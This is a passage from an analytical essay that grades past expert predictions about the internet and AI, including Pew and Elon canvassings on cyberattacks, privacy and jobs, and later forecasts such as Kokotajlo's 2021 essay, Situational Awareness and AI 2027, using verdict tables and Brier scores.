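Three other readings would reverse the verdict, the first by adding up many attacks. Christian Huitema, an engineer at Microsoft, voted yes partly because the theft of trade secrets was already "well worth tens of billions of dollars". DeXpose's *Data Breaches 2025* cites an FBI figure of $20.9 billion for American cybercrime losses in 2025. That total covers a year of separate crimes, but the organisers asked about "a major cyber attack". Jeremy Epstein of the research institute SRI International predicted that damage would grow slowly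 and that people would accept it "as just another cost". His prediction describes the decade better than the yes vote does.

The second reading would count attacks from before the vote, because "by 2025, will … have caused" sets no starting date. In another article, Johansmeyer estimates that the SoBig worm cost $65.2 billion in 2003 and MyDoom $66.6 billion in 2004, both in 2023 prices. If these figures are right, an attack had passed the financial threshold a decade before the vote. But they are among the weakest in the dataset, since many of the early estimates come from popular articles that give no method, and nobody argues that either worm weakened a nation's defences. The third reading would drop the bracketed definition, so SolarWinds would be enough on its own.

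| Reading | Strongest case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One attack after the vote costs at least $20 billion and harms a nation's security | NotPetya: $10 billion worldwide, $560 million in Ukraine | False |
| One attack after the vote costs at least $10 billion, in any countries | NotPetya | True at $10 billion, false at $8 billion |
| One attack causes significant loss of life | None | False |
| One attack gravely harms a nation's security, at any cost | SolarWinds | True |
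| Many attacks together cost at least $20 billion | American cybercrime in 2025 | True |
| One attack at any date costs at least $20 billion | MyDoom | True, if the estimate is sound |

The first row is closest to what the organisers wrote, so the prediction was false. The 61% is not a probability, but treating it as one would give a Brier score of 0.37, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

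The votes also match the written answers poorly. Dave Kissoondoyal, a chief executive, voted yes and then wrote, "I would not say that a major cyber attack will have caused widespread harm". Justin Reich of Harvard voted yes but argued that mutual deterrence had prevented such an attack. Tim Bray, a software engineer, voted no but expected devastating attacks by criminals on companies and perhaps whole economies. Bill Woodcock, who ran an internet infrastructure organisation, gave the best reason for voting no, which was that after 25 years, attacks still didn't have the physical effects that "doomsday-predictors" had feared. In Johansmeyer's figures, about 93% of the losses from multi-victim attacks between 1998 and 2023 came before the end of 2008, so anyone extending the trend from 2014 would also have answered no.

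### Devices, privacy, sharing and fast connections

The Internet of Things refers to everyday objects that exchange data over a network. The organisers asked whether it would have "widespread and beneficial effects", which combines a claim about adoption with a value judgment. By 2025 smart watches, video doorbells and connected cars were common in rich countries, but whether they did more good than harm depends on how a scorer weighs convenience against surveillance.

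The written answers in Pew Research Center's *The Internet of Things Will Thrive by 2025* (2014) are easier to check. Patrick Tucker, a futurist, repeated a forecast by the equipment maker Cisco that there would be 50 billion connected devices in 2020, but industry counts for that year were about 20 billion. Paul Saffo, a forecaster at Stanford University, expected "a strong move away from a single do-everything device", but the phone remained the main device, and most watches and earphones connect to it. A sceptical consultancy founder predicted that networked wearables would "remain a toy for the wealthy", which cheap fitness bands disproved. The same person called a bathroom scale that sends readings to a phone "handy but hardly life-changing", which also describes many of the products people bought.

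The privacy question had more conditions than any other in the round. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of Privacy*, the privacy system had to be secure, popularly accepted and trusted, let businesses make money, and give people easy ways to protect their information. The 55% who said no would be right if any of these conditions failed. The European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018 and California's in 2020, but the United States still had no general federal law in 2025, and polls continued to find most Americans worried about what companies did with their data. John Wilbanks, who worked on open science, had doubted that ten years was "long enough for policy makers to change", and he was right about the federal government. One respondent expected national rules to be "harmonized globally in 2025", and they were not.

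The majority was too hopeful about sharing content. Pew Research Center's *Net Threats* (2014) reports that 65% expected no significant changes for the worse, though some of them described their answer as a hope, not a prediction. India banned TikTok in 2020, and Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in 2022. Campaigners counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 213 five years earlier. A user in France may have noticed little of this. About three billion more people came online, as several respondents had foreseen, but the organisers had asked about obstacles, and access for newcomers doesn't remove those facing people already connected. Saffo correctly predicted that governments would "become more skilled at blocking access to unwelcome sites". Marcel Bullinga, a futurist, wrongly predicted that copyright and patent law would "die away".

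A yes to the question about fast connections could hardly be proved wrong, because nobody had defined "uniquely compelling". The 86% who said yes could point to short-video apps or to the video calls that replaced meetings in 2020. Both run on ordinary broadband, so they probably don't "capitalize" on gigabit speeds, which were 50 to 100 times faster than most Americans' connections in 2014. Rainie told CIO, a technology magazine, that the answers expressed "a 'Field of Dreams' aspiration".

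The most exciting of the specific forecasts in Pew Research Center's *Killer Apps in the Gigabit Age* were the least accurate. Kathryn Campbell, a marketing executive, thought that something like the Holodeck, the simulated room in *Star Trek*, was "within our grasp by 2025". Hal Varian of Google expected remote surgery to become commonplace. Neither happened. Briscoe made a less exciting but more accurate forecast, that businesses would have telepresence good enough to use but not realistic or natural. Danny Gillane, an information professional, expected "more of the same", meaning more entertainment, commerce and communication.

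Under the same scoring as the earlier rounds, the majority's answers scored 2 out of 5 on these questions. Answering no every time would have scored 3. Extending the trends of 2013, when governments were already blocking more sites and cyberattack losses had fallen, would have scored 4.

### The 15 theses

The organisers also asked an open question about the most significant effects of the internet by 2025, and 1,867 people answered it. Staff sorted the answers into 15 theses, of which eight were hopeful, six were less hopeful and one amounted to advice. Nobody voted on the theses, so grading one tests the staff's summary of a theme, not a majority opinion. Several, such as the idea that the internet will flow "like electricity", are too vague to grade, but seven are easier to check.

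| Thesis, shortened | Organisers' label | Position in 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented reality and wearables monitor daily life, especially health | Hopeful | Health trackers were common; augmented reality was not | Partly true |
| More peaceful change, and more uprisings like the Arab Spring | Hopeful | Protesters toppled governments in Sudan, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, often amid violence | Partly true |
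| Borders matter less, and new online "nations" may escape state control | Hopeful | States tightened their control of networks | False |
| The internet becomes "the Internets" | Hopeful | China and Russia filtered heavily; most countries still shared one network | Partly true |
| Online education spreads, with less spent on buildings and teachers | Hopeful | Online courses spread; school spending rose | Partly true |
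| Abuses and abusers "evolve and scale" | Less hopeful | Online fraud and harassment grew | True |
| Governments and corporations assert power, and at times succeed | Less hopeful | Shutdowns and blocking spread | True |

The pessimistic theses were more accurate, but they were also harder to get wrong. The prediction that powerful institutions will "at times" succeed was almost certain to be true, while the thesis on education predicted a saving that could be checked.

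Individual answers in *Digital Life in 2025* range from prescient to badly wrong. John Markoff, a *New York Times* reporter, imagined a phone call in which the voice of a mother or close friend turned out to be malicious software. Criminals were using cloned voices in this way by 2023. An anonymous security architect expected more "dirty-tricks social media" in election campaigns, two years before Russian operatives ran fake accounts during the American presidential race. Bray wrongly expected "the miasma of myth and ignorance and conspiracy theory to recede".

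One respondent, the retired software engineer Robert McGrath, gave a probability, putting the odds at "50/50" that cyberattacks would effectively destroy the internet by 2025. That earns a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, while a forecast of 2% would have scored 0.0004. Vint Cerf, a designer of the internet's basic protocols, wrote that "we may finally get to Internet voting" if authentication improved, which is too hedged for a scorer to mark wrong. Jim Hendler, a computer scientist, wrote that 2025 "won't look all that different from today", with major forces just starting to build. His answer, one of the least vivid in the report, was one of the more accurate about daily life online.

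### What the 2016 and 2017 rounds predicted

According to Elon University, more than 1,500 people answered five questions about the next decade in the summer of 2016. That decade ended in the summer of 2026, but most of the answers still can't be graded because the organisers had gone back to broad questions without thresholds.

| Question about the decade to 2026 | Vote | Position in 2026 | Verdict |
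|---|---|---|---|
| Will fear of attacks make many people disconnect, or will connectivity keep growing? | 85% more connected, 15% disconnect | Few people disconnected | More connected: true |
| Will bad actors and trolls shape online discourse more, or less? | 39% more, 42% no major change, 19% less | Severe harassment rose, at least until 2020 | Leans towards "more" |
| Will trust in online activities grow, or shrink? | 48% grow, 28% stay the same, 24% shrink | People did more online but worried about fraud and fakes | Cannot be decided |
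| Will the benefits of algorithms outweigh the harms? | 38% benefits, 37% harms, 25% about equal | No agreed way to weigh them | Cannot be decided |
| Will new programmes train large numbers of workers for future jobs? | 70% yes, 30% no | No agreed measure of success | Cannot be decided |

The one clearly correct prediction, on connectivity, had the largest majority and was for an existing trend to continue. People had good reason to distrust their devices but kept buying them, so a respondent who looked only at the risks would have chosen the wrong answer.

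Of the other predictions, those about online discourse come closest to being settled. In Pew's polls of random samples of American adults, 41% had experienced online harassment in both 2017 and 2020, but the share reporting its more severe forms, such as stalking and physical threats, rose from 18% to 25%. The unchanged overall rate is consistent with the view of the 42% of experts who expected no major change, while the rise in severe harassment is consistent with the view of the 39% who expected things to get worse. These polls don't cover the later years to 2026 or the tone of discussion, which the organisers had also asked about.

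The 2017 question asked whether trusted methods would block false narratives online by the summer of 2027. Respondents split almost evenly, with 51% expecting no improvement and 49% expecting some, so neither outcome will show much about the group's foresight. Events up to late 2026 favour the pessimists. In 2025, for example, Meta began replacing its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users. A further question, asked in the winter of 2017–18, was whether digital life would help or harm people's well-being over the period to about the start of 2028.

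### Did a shorter horizon help?

In the summer of 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, Pew and Elon asked experts what the "new normal" would look like in 2025. The horizon was four and a half years, less than half the usual length. Of 915 respondents, 47% thought life would be worse for most people in 2025 than before the pandemic, 39% thought it would be better, and 14% expected little difference.

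The vote can't be graded, because "better" and "worse" had no measure and a scorer could reach any of the three answers by choosing the indicator. World life expectancy fell sharply in 2020 and 2021 and was back at about its 2019 level by 2024, which supports the 14% who expected little change. But prices had risen steeply in many countries, and there were large wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, which supports the 47% who expected life to be worse.

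The organisers' headline was that the new normal would be more "tech-driven", and that part came true. Americans were working about a quarter of their paid days from home in 2025, several times the 2019 share, and doctors saw more patients by video than before the pandemic. But people had already moved their work, schooling and medical appointments online when the experts answered, so assuming that the trend would continue gives the same forecast, that some of this would last. The forecast still took judgment, since many employers expected everyone to return to the office.

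The comparison with longer horizons is therefore weak evidence that predicting four years ahead is easier than predicting ten. The experts of 2016 were just as right about connectivity a decade ahead, because they too were extending a trend they could already see. The shorter horizon also didn't make "better" easier to measure. The 2014 cyberattack question can be judged more firmly than the 2020 question, despite its eleven-year horizon, because it stated a threshold.

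## Essay predictions about AI that can already be checked

In the 2013–14 round, the organisers also asked whether AI applications and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025", a deadline that passed at the end of that year. Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) reports that 48% of the 1,896 people who answered said yes and 52% said no. The 52% were closer to the truth, although labour-market data can't settle the question as the organisers worded it.

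The written answers are easier to grade. Respondents who expected rapid change predicted AI's capabilities fairly well but its effects on society badly. The same is broadly true of later essays about AI by single authors and small teams.

### Did AI and robots destroy more jobs than they created?

According to the organisers' summary, many of the 48% expected "masses of people who are effectively unemployable" and breakdowns in the social order, but neither had happened by the end of 2025. American employers then had about 20 million more jobs on their payrolls than at the end of 2013, and unemployment had fallen from 6.7% to 4.4%.

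Growth in total employment doesn't show whether AI and robots created more jobs than they destroyed. Suppose they had destroyed six million jobs and created four million, while population growth and demand for health care added 22 million. Payrolls would have grown by 20 million even though the technology destroyed more jobs than it created. Economists therefore have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without the technology, usually by comparing workers or places that it affected a great deal with others that it affected less.

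The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each additional robot per thousand workers in the United States lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points between 1990 and 2007. Researchers who studied Germany found that robots reduced the number of factory jobs but that service firms added about as many.

The 2025 evidence on how AI affects work is mixed. Stanford economists used payroll records to study occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. They found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. Yale researchers found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of technological change. A study of Danish workers ruled out chatbots having an average effect of more than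 about 1% on pay or hours.

Based on these studies, a large net loss of jobs by the end of 2025 is very unlikely. They can't show whether the effect was slightly positive or slightly negative, because comparing more and less exposed workers misses any effect AI had on both groups. New jobs are especially hard to trace to their cause. An unnamed computer scientist at Princeton University predicted in the canvassing that the new jobs "will be diffuse" and that it would be difficult to say what part robots had played in creating them.

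The pessimists' case grew stronger in early 2026, when government statisticians revised American job growth for 2025 down to fewer than 200,000 jobs. But tariffs also rose in 2025, immigration fell and the federal government cut its workforce, so the slowdown may have had little to do with AI.

Respondents also read the question in different ways. Alex Halavais, a social scientist at Arizona State University, voted yes partly because he thought the technologies had "probably already replaced more jobs than they have created", so he was counting losses from long before the vote. Oscar Gandy of the University of Pennsylvania was sure the answer was yes if "displaced" included people who moved to lower-paid work. Jeremy Epstein of SRI International voted yes but expected the net loss to be "fairly small". Bob Briscoe of British Telecom also answered yes but expected unemployment to stay at similar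 levels. John Markoff of *The New York Times* complained that the form did not allow his answer, "too hard to predict".

Under the rules used for the earlier rounds, the prediction cannot be decided, though the evidence leans towards no. If the 48% were a probability and the outcome were "no", its Brier score would be 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

Some of the 52% were right for the wrong reason. They argued that AI would not advance enough in ten years to affect the job market. Michael Glassman of Ohio State University wrote that "people are going to be surprised how limited it is". AI advanced much further than they expected, and most people kept their jobs anyway. Respondents who argued from history did better. Jonathan Grudin, a researcher at Microsoft, pointed out that the number of jobs had grown with the world's population and that there was "no shortage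 of things that need to be done".

Two written answers fit the Stanford finding about young workers better than the vote does. Paul Saffo told readers to worry less about losing their current job and more about "the job you will never be offered". Mike Osswald, an executive at the marketing company Hanson, expected businesses to move older staff into other work and stop hiring younger people. Neither man foresaw the kind of AI involved, but both described how an employer can cut jobs without dismissing anyone.

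### Twenty written predictions

The predictions in the next table come from the report's key findings, its chapter on AI and robotics in 2025 and its chapters on each camp's arguments. Each could be checked at the end of 2025. Mike Roberts, an internet pioneer, gave no year, but 12 years is a fair test of "years, not decades". The table excludes policy advice and claims that depended on an unmet condition.

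The table's twenty predictions cover what the technology can do, how widely people use it and how it affects society. Within each type, half come from people who expected a large change and half from people who expected a small one. Selecting predictions after the event can still favour one side unintentionally, and a different twenty would give different totals. The outcomes are based mostly on general knowledge of 2025.

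| Type | Change expected | Prediction for 2025, shortened | Position at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Large | Online, it is often hard to tell a person from a program (Judith Donath, Harvard) | Chatbots wrote fluently, and cloned voices fooled relatives | True |
| Capability | Large | AI passes adult reading comprehension tests by 2020 (unnamed software engineer) | Models matched people on a narrow test in 2018 and on broad exams by 2023 | Partly true |
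| Capability | Large | Human avatars "with substantial work capability" are years away, not decades (Mike Roberts) | Software agents wrote code and answered customers, mostly under supervision | Partly true |
| Capability | Small | Autonomous devices are not "truly autonomous" (David Clark, MIT) | Robotaxis had nobody at the wheel, but kept to mapped areas and had remote staff to help | Partly true |
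| Capability | Small | AI is surprisingly limited and cannot do critical tasks (Michael Glassman) | Most people were surprised by how much it could do | False |
| Capability | Small | Researchers still lack the ideas that AI and robotics need (John Lazzaro, Berkeley) | They had found them for language, but not for household robots | Partly true |
| Use | Large | Most consumer services move towards self-service (Glenn Edens, PARC) | Banking apps, ordering screens and self-checkouts were common | True |
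| Use | Large | A digital assistant all but replaces administrative help for creative workers (unnamed chief executive) | Agents could book a trip, but few people relied on them | False |
| Use | Large | AIs review X-rays, and people step in only when the machines disagree (Stowe Boyd) | Radiologists still read scans, often with AI help | False |
| Use | Large | Robotic pods across the country take blood pressure and draw blood (Daren Brabham) | Very few existed; Forward, a company that tried them, closed in 2024 | False |
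| Use | Small | Self-driving cars are rare outside "a few isolated geographies" (Doc Searls) | Robotaxis ran in a limited number of American and Chinese cities | True |
| Use | Small | People still wait on tables in mid-priced restaurants (Fred Hapgood) | They did | True |
| Use | Small | Society tries machines as caregivers and gives up (Valerie Bock) | Care robots stayed rare after many trials, but companies kept developing them | Partly true |
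| Use | Small | Robots and AI tools are too expensive for everyday use (Uta Russmann) | Chatbots were free; capable robots were expensive | Partly true |
| Effects | Large | Jobs reviewing legal documents vanish except for the hardest cases (unnamed attorney) | Firms still hired reviewers, and American legal employment had grown | False |
| Effects | Large | Automation has caused the first major social unrest (Vytautas Butrimas) | It had not | False |
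| Effects | Large | The conventional work week gets shorter (Hal Varian, Google) | The average American work week barely changed | False |
| Effects | Small | Self-driving cars have not displaced truck or livery drivers (Henning Schulzrinne, Columbia) | The United States still had millions of professional drivers | True |
| Effects | Small | AI has not shifted employment rates significantly (unnamed professor in Wales) | No study had found a large shift | True |
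| Effects | Small | Highly visible failures cause widespread scepticism (unnamed network employee) | Chatbots invented legal cases, a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and polls found wide distrust | True |

A true prediction earns one point and a partly true one earns half a point. Each type earns exactly half of its available points, but this result is not very informative, because the list balances opposed views and when one side is right, the other is often wrong. The split between the two sides is more informative.

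| Type of prediction | People who expected a large change | People who expected a small change |
|---|---|---|
| What the technology can do | 2 of 3 points | 1 of 3 |
| How widely people use it | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Its social effects | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Twenty hand-picked predictions can't prove a general rule, but the pattern fits the results for 2020, when predictions that needed several organisations to change together failed. A laboratory on its own can give a machine a new ability, but a large social effect such as mass unemployment also requires many people to choose to use that ability and to act in the same direction before the deadline. Someone who predicts such an effect has to be right about each of these steps.

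A forecaster can correctly predict that AI will get better at a task but be wrong about how that will affect jobs. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but it also employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Prospect. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

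Claims about job losses often skip the same steps. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025*, Newport criticises an article in which the educator Sal Khan predicted that AI would displace workers on a scale that few people realise. Part of Khan's evidence was that someone had told him AI agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of his call-centre staff, but nobody had yet replaced them.

Clark and Roberts made seemingly opposite predictions, and both were half right because neither defined his key term. Clark was wrong if "truly autonomous" means that nobody sits at the wheel, but right if it means that a car can go anywhere without help. He also expected automation to improve services "with the same level of human involvement", which is harder to defend for driverless taxis.

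Respondents to the canvassing disagreed widely about self-driving cars. Vint Cerf of Google thought them "very likely by 2025", while an unnamed business school professor wrote that they "will not make it into use". William Schrader, who co-founded an early internet provider, expected that society would not let them roam freely. Searls gave the most useful answer because he named the obstacle, a century of norms and overlapping regulations that would take many trials to adapt, and described what partial success would look like.

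By the end of 2026, some of these verdicts had shifted, mostly in favour of people who had expected more from AI. AI agents could complete longer tasks with less supervision, so Roberts's prediction is now close to fully true. For the same reason, the digital assistant that the chief executive promised for 2025 looks late rather than mistaken. Robotaxis reached more cities, which weakens Clark's case. The predictions about unrest and shorter working weeks had still missed their date.

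### Did anyone foresee general-purpose language models?

None of the published answers describes a single program that anyone can ask to write an essay, translate a contract, explain a diagnosis or produce working software. Several respondents came close to parts of it. Cerf expected conversations with computers and thought Google search was "likely to become a dialog", which Google has offered since 2025. Varian imagined assistants that would infer what people wanted and give them access to all human knowledge. David Organ, who ran a video-subtitling company, expected people to find it natural to talk to computers and be understood. All three were extrapolating from products that existed or were in development, such as Siri and IBM's Watson, and none suggested that the assistant would do the user's own work.

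The closest answer in spirit came from the unnamed software engineer who gave a date for the reading tests. The engineer argued that AI had been oversold for so long that people had forgotten about it, so its progress would "take people by surprise by 2025". The engineer also warned that the skills needed to manage AI would be beyond 95% of people. This describes chatbots poorly, since people operate them by typing ordinary sentences.

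Lazzaro, an engineer at Berkeley, doubted the optimists' argument that racks of graphics chips made with a 5-nanometre process might match the brain's pattern recognition. He reasoned that fundamental ideas take decades to work out and "we would know it was coming by now". Companies later trained large language models on chips of that generation. The missing idea, a network design called the transformer, appeared in 2017, three years after the report. Lazzaro argued carefully, but he assumed that ideas would spread at their usual speed.

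The chief executive of a company that built "intelligent machines" was further off, expecting most service work to survive for "another 50 years or so past 2025", until computers could handle human language more accurately. Celia Pearce of Georgia Tech expected a move away from AI and towards crowdsourcing.

Because so few people expected machines to handle language well, many also misjudged which work AI would reach first. Among the 52%, a common reassurance was that people would always have to design and program the machines. Amy Webb, who ran a strategy firm, wrote that "an army of talented coders is needed". Joe Kochan, an executive at US Ignite, thought that programming robots would still take more effort than the robots saved. Many of the 48% expected drivers, warehouse staff and food workers to lose their jobs first. Programming became one of the first occupations in which AI did a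 large share of the daily work, while waiters and truck drivers saw little change. JP Rangaswami of Salesforce had the order right, writing that the impact on service workers would stay relatively low but that for knowledge workers it would be "transformational".

The canvassing therefore mentioned most of the elements of a chatbot, but in separate answers that otherwise disagreed, and a reader in 2014 had no way to combine them.

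### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published an essay predicting what would happen each year from 2022 to 2026. It was one connected account, unlike the separate answers in a canvassing. He expected companies to turn text-predicting programs into chatbots, then let the chatbots write "notes to self" while working out an answer. After that, he expected several AI agents to call on one another and check each other's work, an arrangement he called a bureaucracy. The industry went through roughly these steps at about the times he gave.

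Kokotajlo explained his method to Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He looked at what existed, asked what the obvious next step was, and used that step as the starting point for the following year. He also extended the trend in the size of AI models. He thinks he "got lucky" with the exact years.

Published gradings of the essay are favourable, but less so than its reputation. In *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far*, Spicer grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. The printed totals are 8 partly correct and 6 incorrect, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7, the counts needed to reach 35.

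| Year predicted | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Incorrect | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 67% |

Accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for predictions three years ahead than for predictions one year ahead. Spicer expected some decline, since each year of the story builds on the one before. A reader impressed by the predictions for the first years would have been too confident in the later ones.

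Most of the clear mistakes were about society, manufacturing and geopolitics. Kokotajlo expected a flood of AI propaganda to split the public into groups with separate online worlds, so separate that a Mormon coalition might build its own internet. In the interview he says he "basically missed this", but adds that nobody outside the bot farms and platforms can measure how much bots sway opinion. He expected new chip factories to ease the shortage of AI chips by 2024, but the factories ran late. He also expected the fight over American chip restrictions on China to come in 2024, but it began in 2022.

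He also underestimated some changes. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but the number had passed a billion. When Collier suggested that he had underestimated delays in the physical world, he replied that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. Robotaxis were carrying paying passengers by then.

### Situational Awareness

In a 165-page essay published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He also argued that the United States would race China to build them.

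The most detailed public verdicts on Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* are in *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, from mid-2026. It lists three of eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Those on track concern AI's abilities and investment in it. Aschenbrenner expected models to outperform college graduates on knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, and a leading model scored about 83% on GDPval, a test built from professional tasks. Spending on data centres exceeded his projections. The prediction marked wrong was that freely available models would fade, leaving the United States with a lasting lead. Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best American ones. The claim about AI researchers was still open, with a deadline at the end of 2027.

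Jamie Harris's *How did Leo do* (March 2026) instead called revenue the essay's "clearest miss". Aschenbrenner had forecast sales at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate at the time of the evaluation was $60 billion. Harris softened the wording after a commenter replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, wasn't so bad.

The commenter's forecast was not far wrong, though it may have been a few months early. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026).

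Another commenter objected that Harris had neglected the arms race with China, which was central to the essay, and Harris added a section on it. Commenters also disagreed about Chinese companies, with one claiming that they only copied other models' output and another replying that they had become much more competitive. So the essay's overall grade depends a good deal on whether the grader gives more weight to spending figures or to geopolitics.

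The two gradings are also less independent than they look. Harris used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to check the claims and Google's Gemini to criticise the result. The scorecard also relied on Claude for much of its research and drew on Harris's evaluation. If Claude misread a claim, both gradings could contain the same mistake.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and several co-authors returned to the year-by-year form in April 2025 with AI 2027, a story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people. The group's results for 2025 are in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which estimates how fast events moved compared with the story rather than counting correct predictions. A pace of 65% means that a development the story places 12 months after publication arrives after about 18 months.

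By this measure, progress on the numerical predictions ran at about 65% of the story's speed, and most of the descriptive predictions were on pace. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Forecasters in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overshot, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. The story also correctly predicted advertisements for AI "personal assistants" that few people would use.

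In a second grading in August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the story's. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress caught up with the story, because the comparison dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions. The update judged the story's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. The largest error was about public attention. The survey chosen to measure it showed no rise in how much people cared about AI, though the authors suspected that it was a poor measure. The story also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, which had not happened.

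Measuring pace suits a story whose events may come late, and it gives the forecasters a way to adjust their forecasts. It also makes it hard for a forecast to fail, because any progress in the right direction produces a positive percentage. An unlucky forecaster and a badly mistaken one can both report that the world is "behind schedule". A reader can guard against this by checking the predictions that were due on fixed dates. The forecasters averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%, and they deserve credit for choosing this less flattering figure. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of those predictions were about computing power.

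Much of what they graded in the first round also looked at most nine months ahead, and they admit that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they wrote it. The story's most important claims are about 2027, and nobody can grade those yet.

These three essays did better on technology than on society, as the 2014 respondents who expected large changes had done. Their main errors include online propaganda, the fading of open models, public attention and the Chinese government's plans. They differ from the 2014 answers on how widely people would use the technology. Kokotajlo underestimated how many people would use chatbots, and revenue in 2025 slightly exceeded the figure in AI 2027. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, whereas a care robot or a diagnostic pod needs a building, a budget and often a licence.

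### A sceptical essay

The best-known counterpart to these stories is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They use the phrase to describe today's AI, make a prediction about the foreseeable future and advise on how to treat AI. Electricity and the internet count as normal too, so "normal" does not mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

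That breadth makes the essay hard to grade. Rapid gains in ability would not refute it, because it predicts that the effects of AI will depend on how quickly people and institutions adapt. Slow adoption would fit the essay, and so would a change as large as electrification if it took decades. The Mayo Clinic's experience fits it well, but one hospital is weak evidence for a theory about a whole economy. The spread of chatbots to more than a billion users within a few years is harder to reconcile with slow adoption, although many of those people use them only occasionally.

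In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and writers from the other camp made a more testable prediction. They expected AI systems to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029, and to remain unsuitable where errors are intolerable. They also agreed that AI's economic impact would be comparable to the internet's. The date makes the prediction easier to check, but almost any system fails at some routine task, so a scorer would have to name the tasks now. Because both camps made the prediction, its outcome can't show which of them understands AI better.

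The sceptics' essay is therefore less likely to be wrong than the three stories, but it is also less informative about any given year. Counting the mistakes in each favours the essay because it makes fewer specific predictions.

### Remembering only the essays that came true

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is influential partly because of how people have retold it. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right" in *Introducing AI 2027*, then listed some exceptions. Alexander also co-wrote AI 2027, so the earlier essay's reputation helped promote his own project. Collier called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Spicer judged 19 of 35 predictions fully correct, which is impressive for an essay written before ChatGPT but well short of "all".

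The larger problem is that nobody has a list of everyone who wrote in 2021 about AI's next five years, so readers can't tell whether Kokotajlo was the best of ten writers, which would be strong evidence of skill, or the luckiest of several thousand. Interviewers seek out the author whose predictions came true, and the others are forgotten. His detailed reasoning about each step makes pure luck unlikely, but nobody knows how many essays with equally detailed reasoning were wrong.

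Kokotajlo makes a similar argument when he tells Collier that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked". As evidence, he cites Shane Legg, who was already predicting human-level AI for the late 2020s some twenty years earlier. Legg is easy to remember because he went on to co-found DeepMind. Kokotajlo concedes that some people, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, were too optimistic.

Several predictions from the same industry have failed. Elon Musk said chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected fully autonomous AIs to enter the workforce, and Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all software code by the end of that year. None of this had happened by January 2026, according to *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026). Amodei's forecast later came true at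 his own company, Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). But his forecast covered all software, and most other companies were well short of that share.

A few people keep records of predictions that include the misses. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, by the end of 2025, when the best actual score was 37.2%. It also lists a failed prediction that within six months a small model would match GPT-4 while learning continuously. The State of AI Report's record of its own forecasts has 33 full hits and 23 misses. Readers can use such records to work out how often a forecaster is right, which they can't do from the story of one successful essay.

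Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 essay should make readers trust AI 2027, and he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He explained that the 2021 essay followed AI through about three changes, from predicting text to generating it, then to reasoning in steps, and then to acting as an agent. AI 2027 requires several more, including AI that learns continuously and AI that speeds up its own development, and a mistake about any one of them would make its later predictions less reliable.

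## Delphi panels and published technology forecasts

Unlike respondents to a canvassing, members of a Delphi panel answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute in California, developed the method, and governments have used it to forecast technology since the 1960s. Later researchers checked which forecasts from some of these studies, and from books and official reports, had come true. The success rates they found range from 14% to about 80%, largely because they disagreed about what counts as a success.

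### How a Delphi panel works

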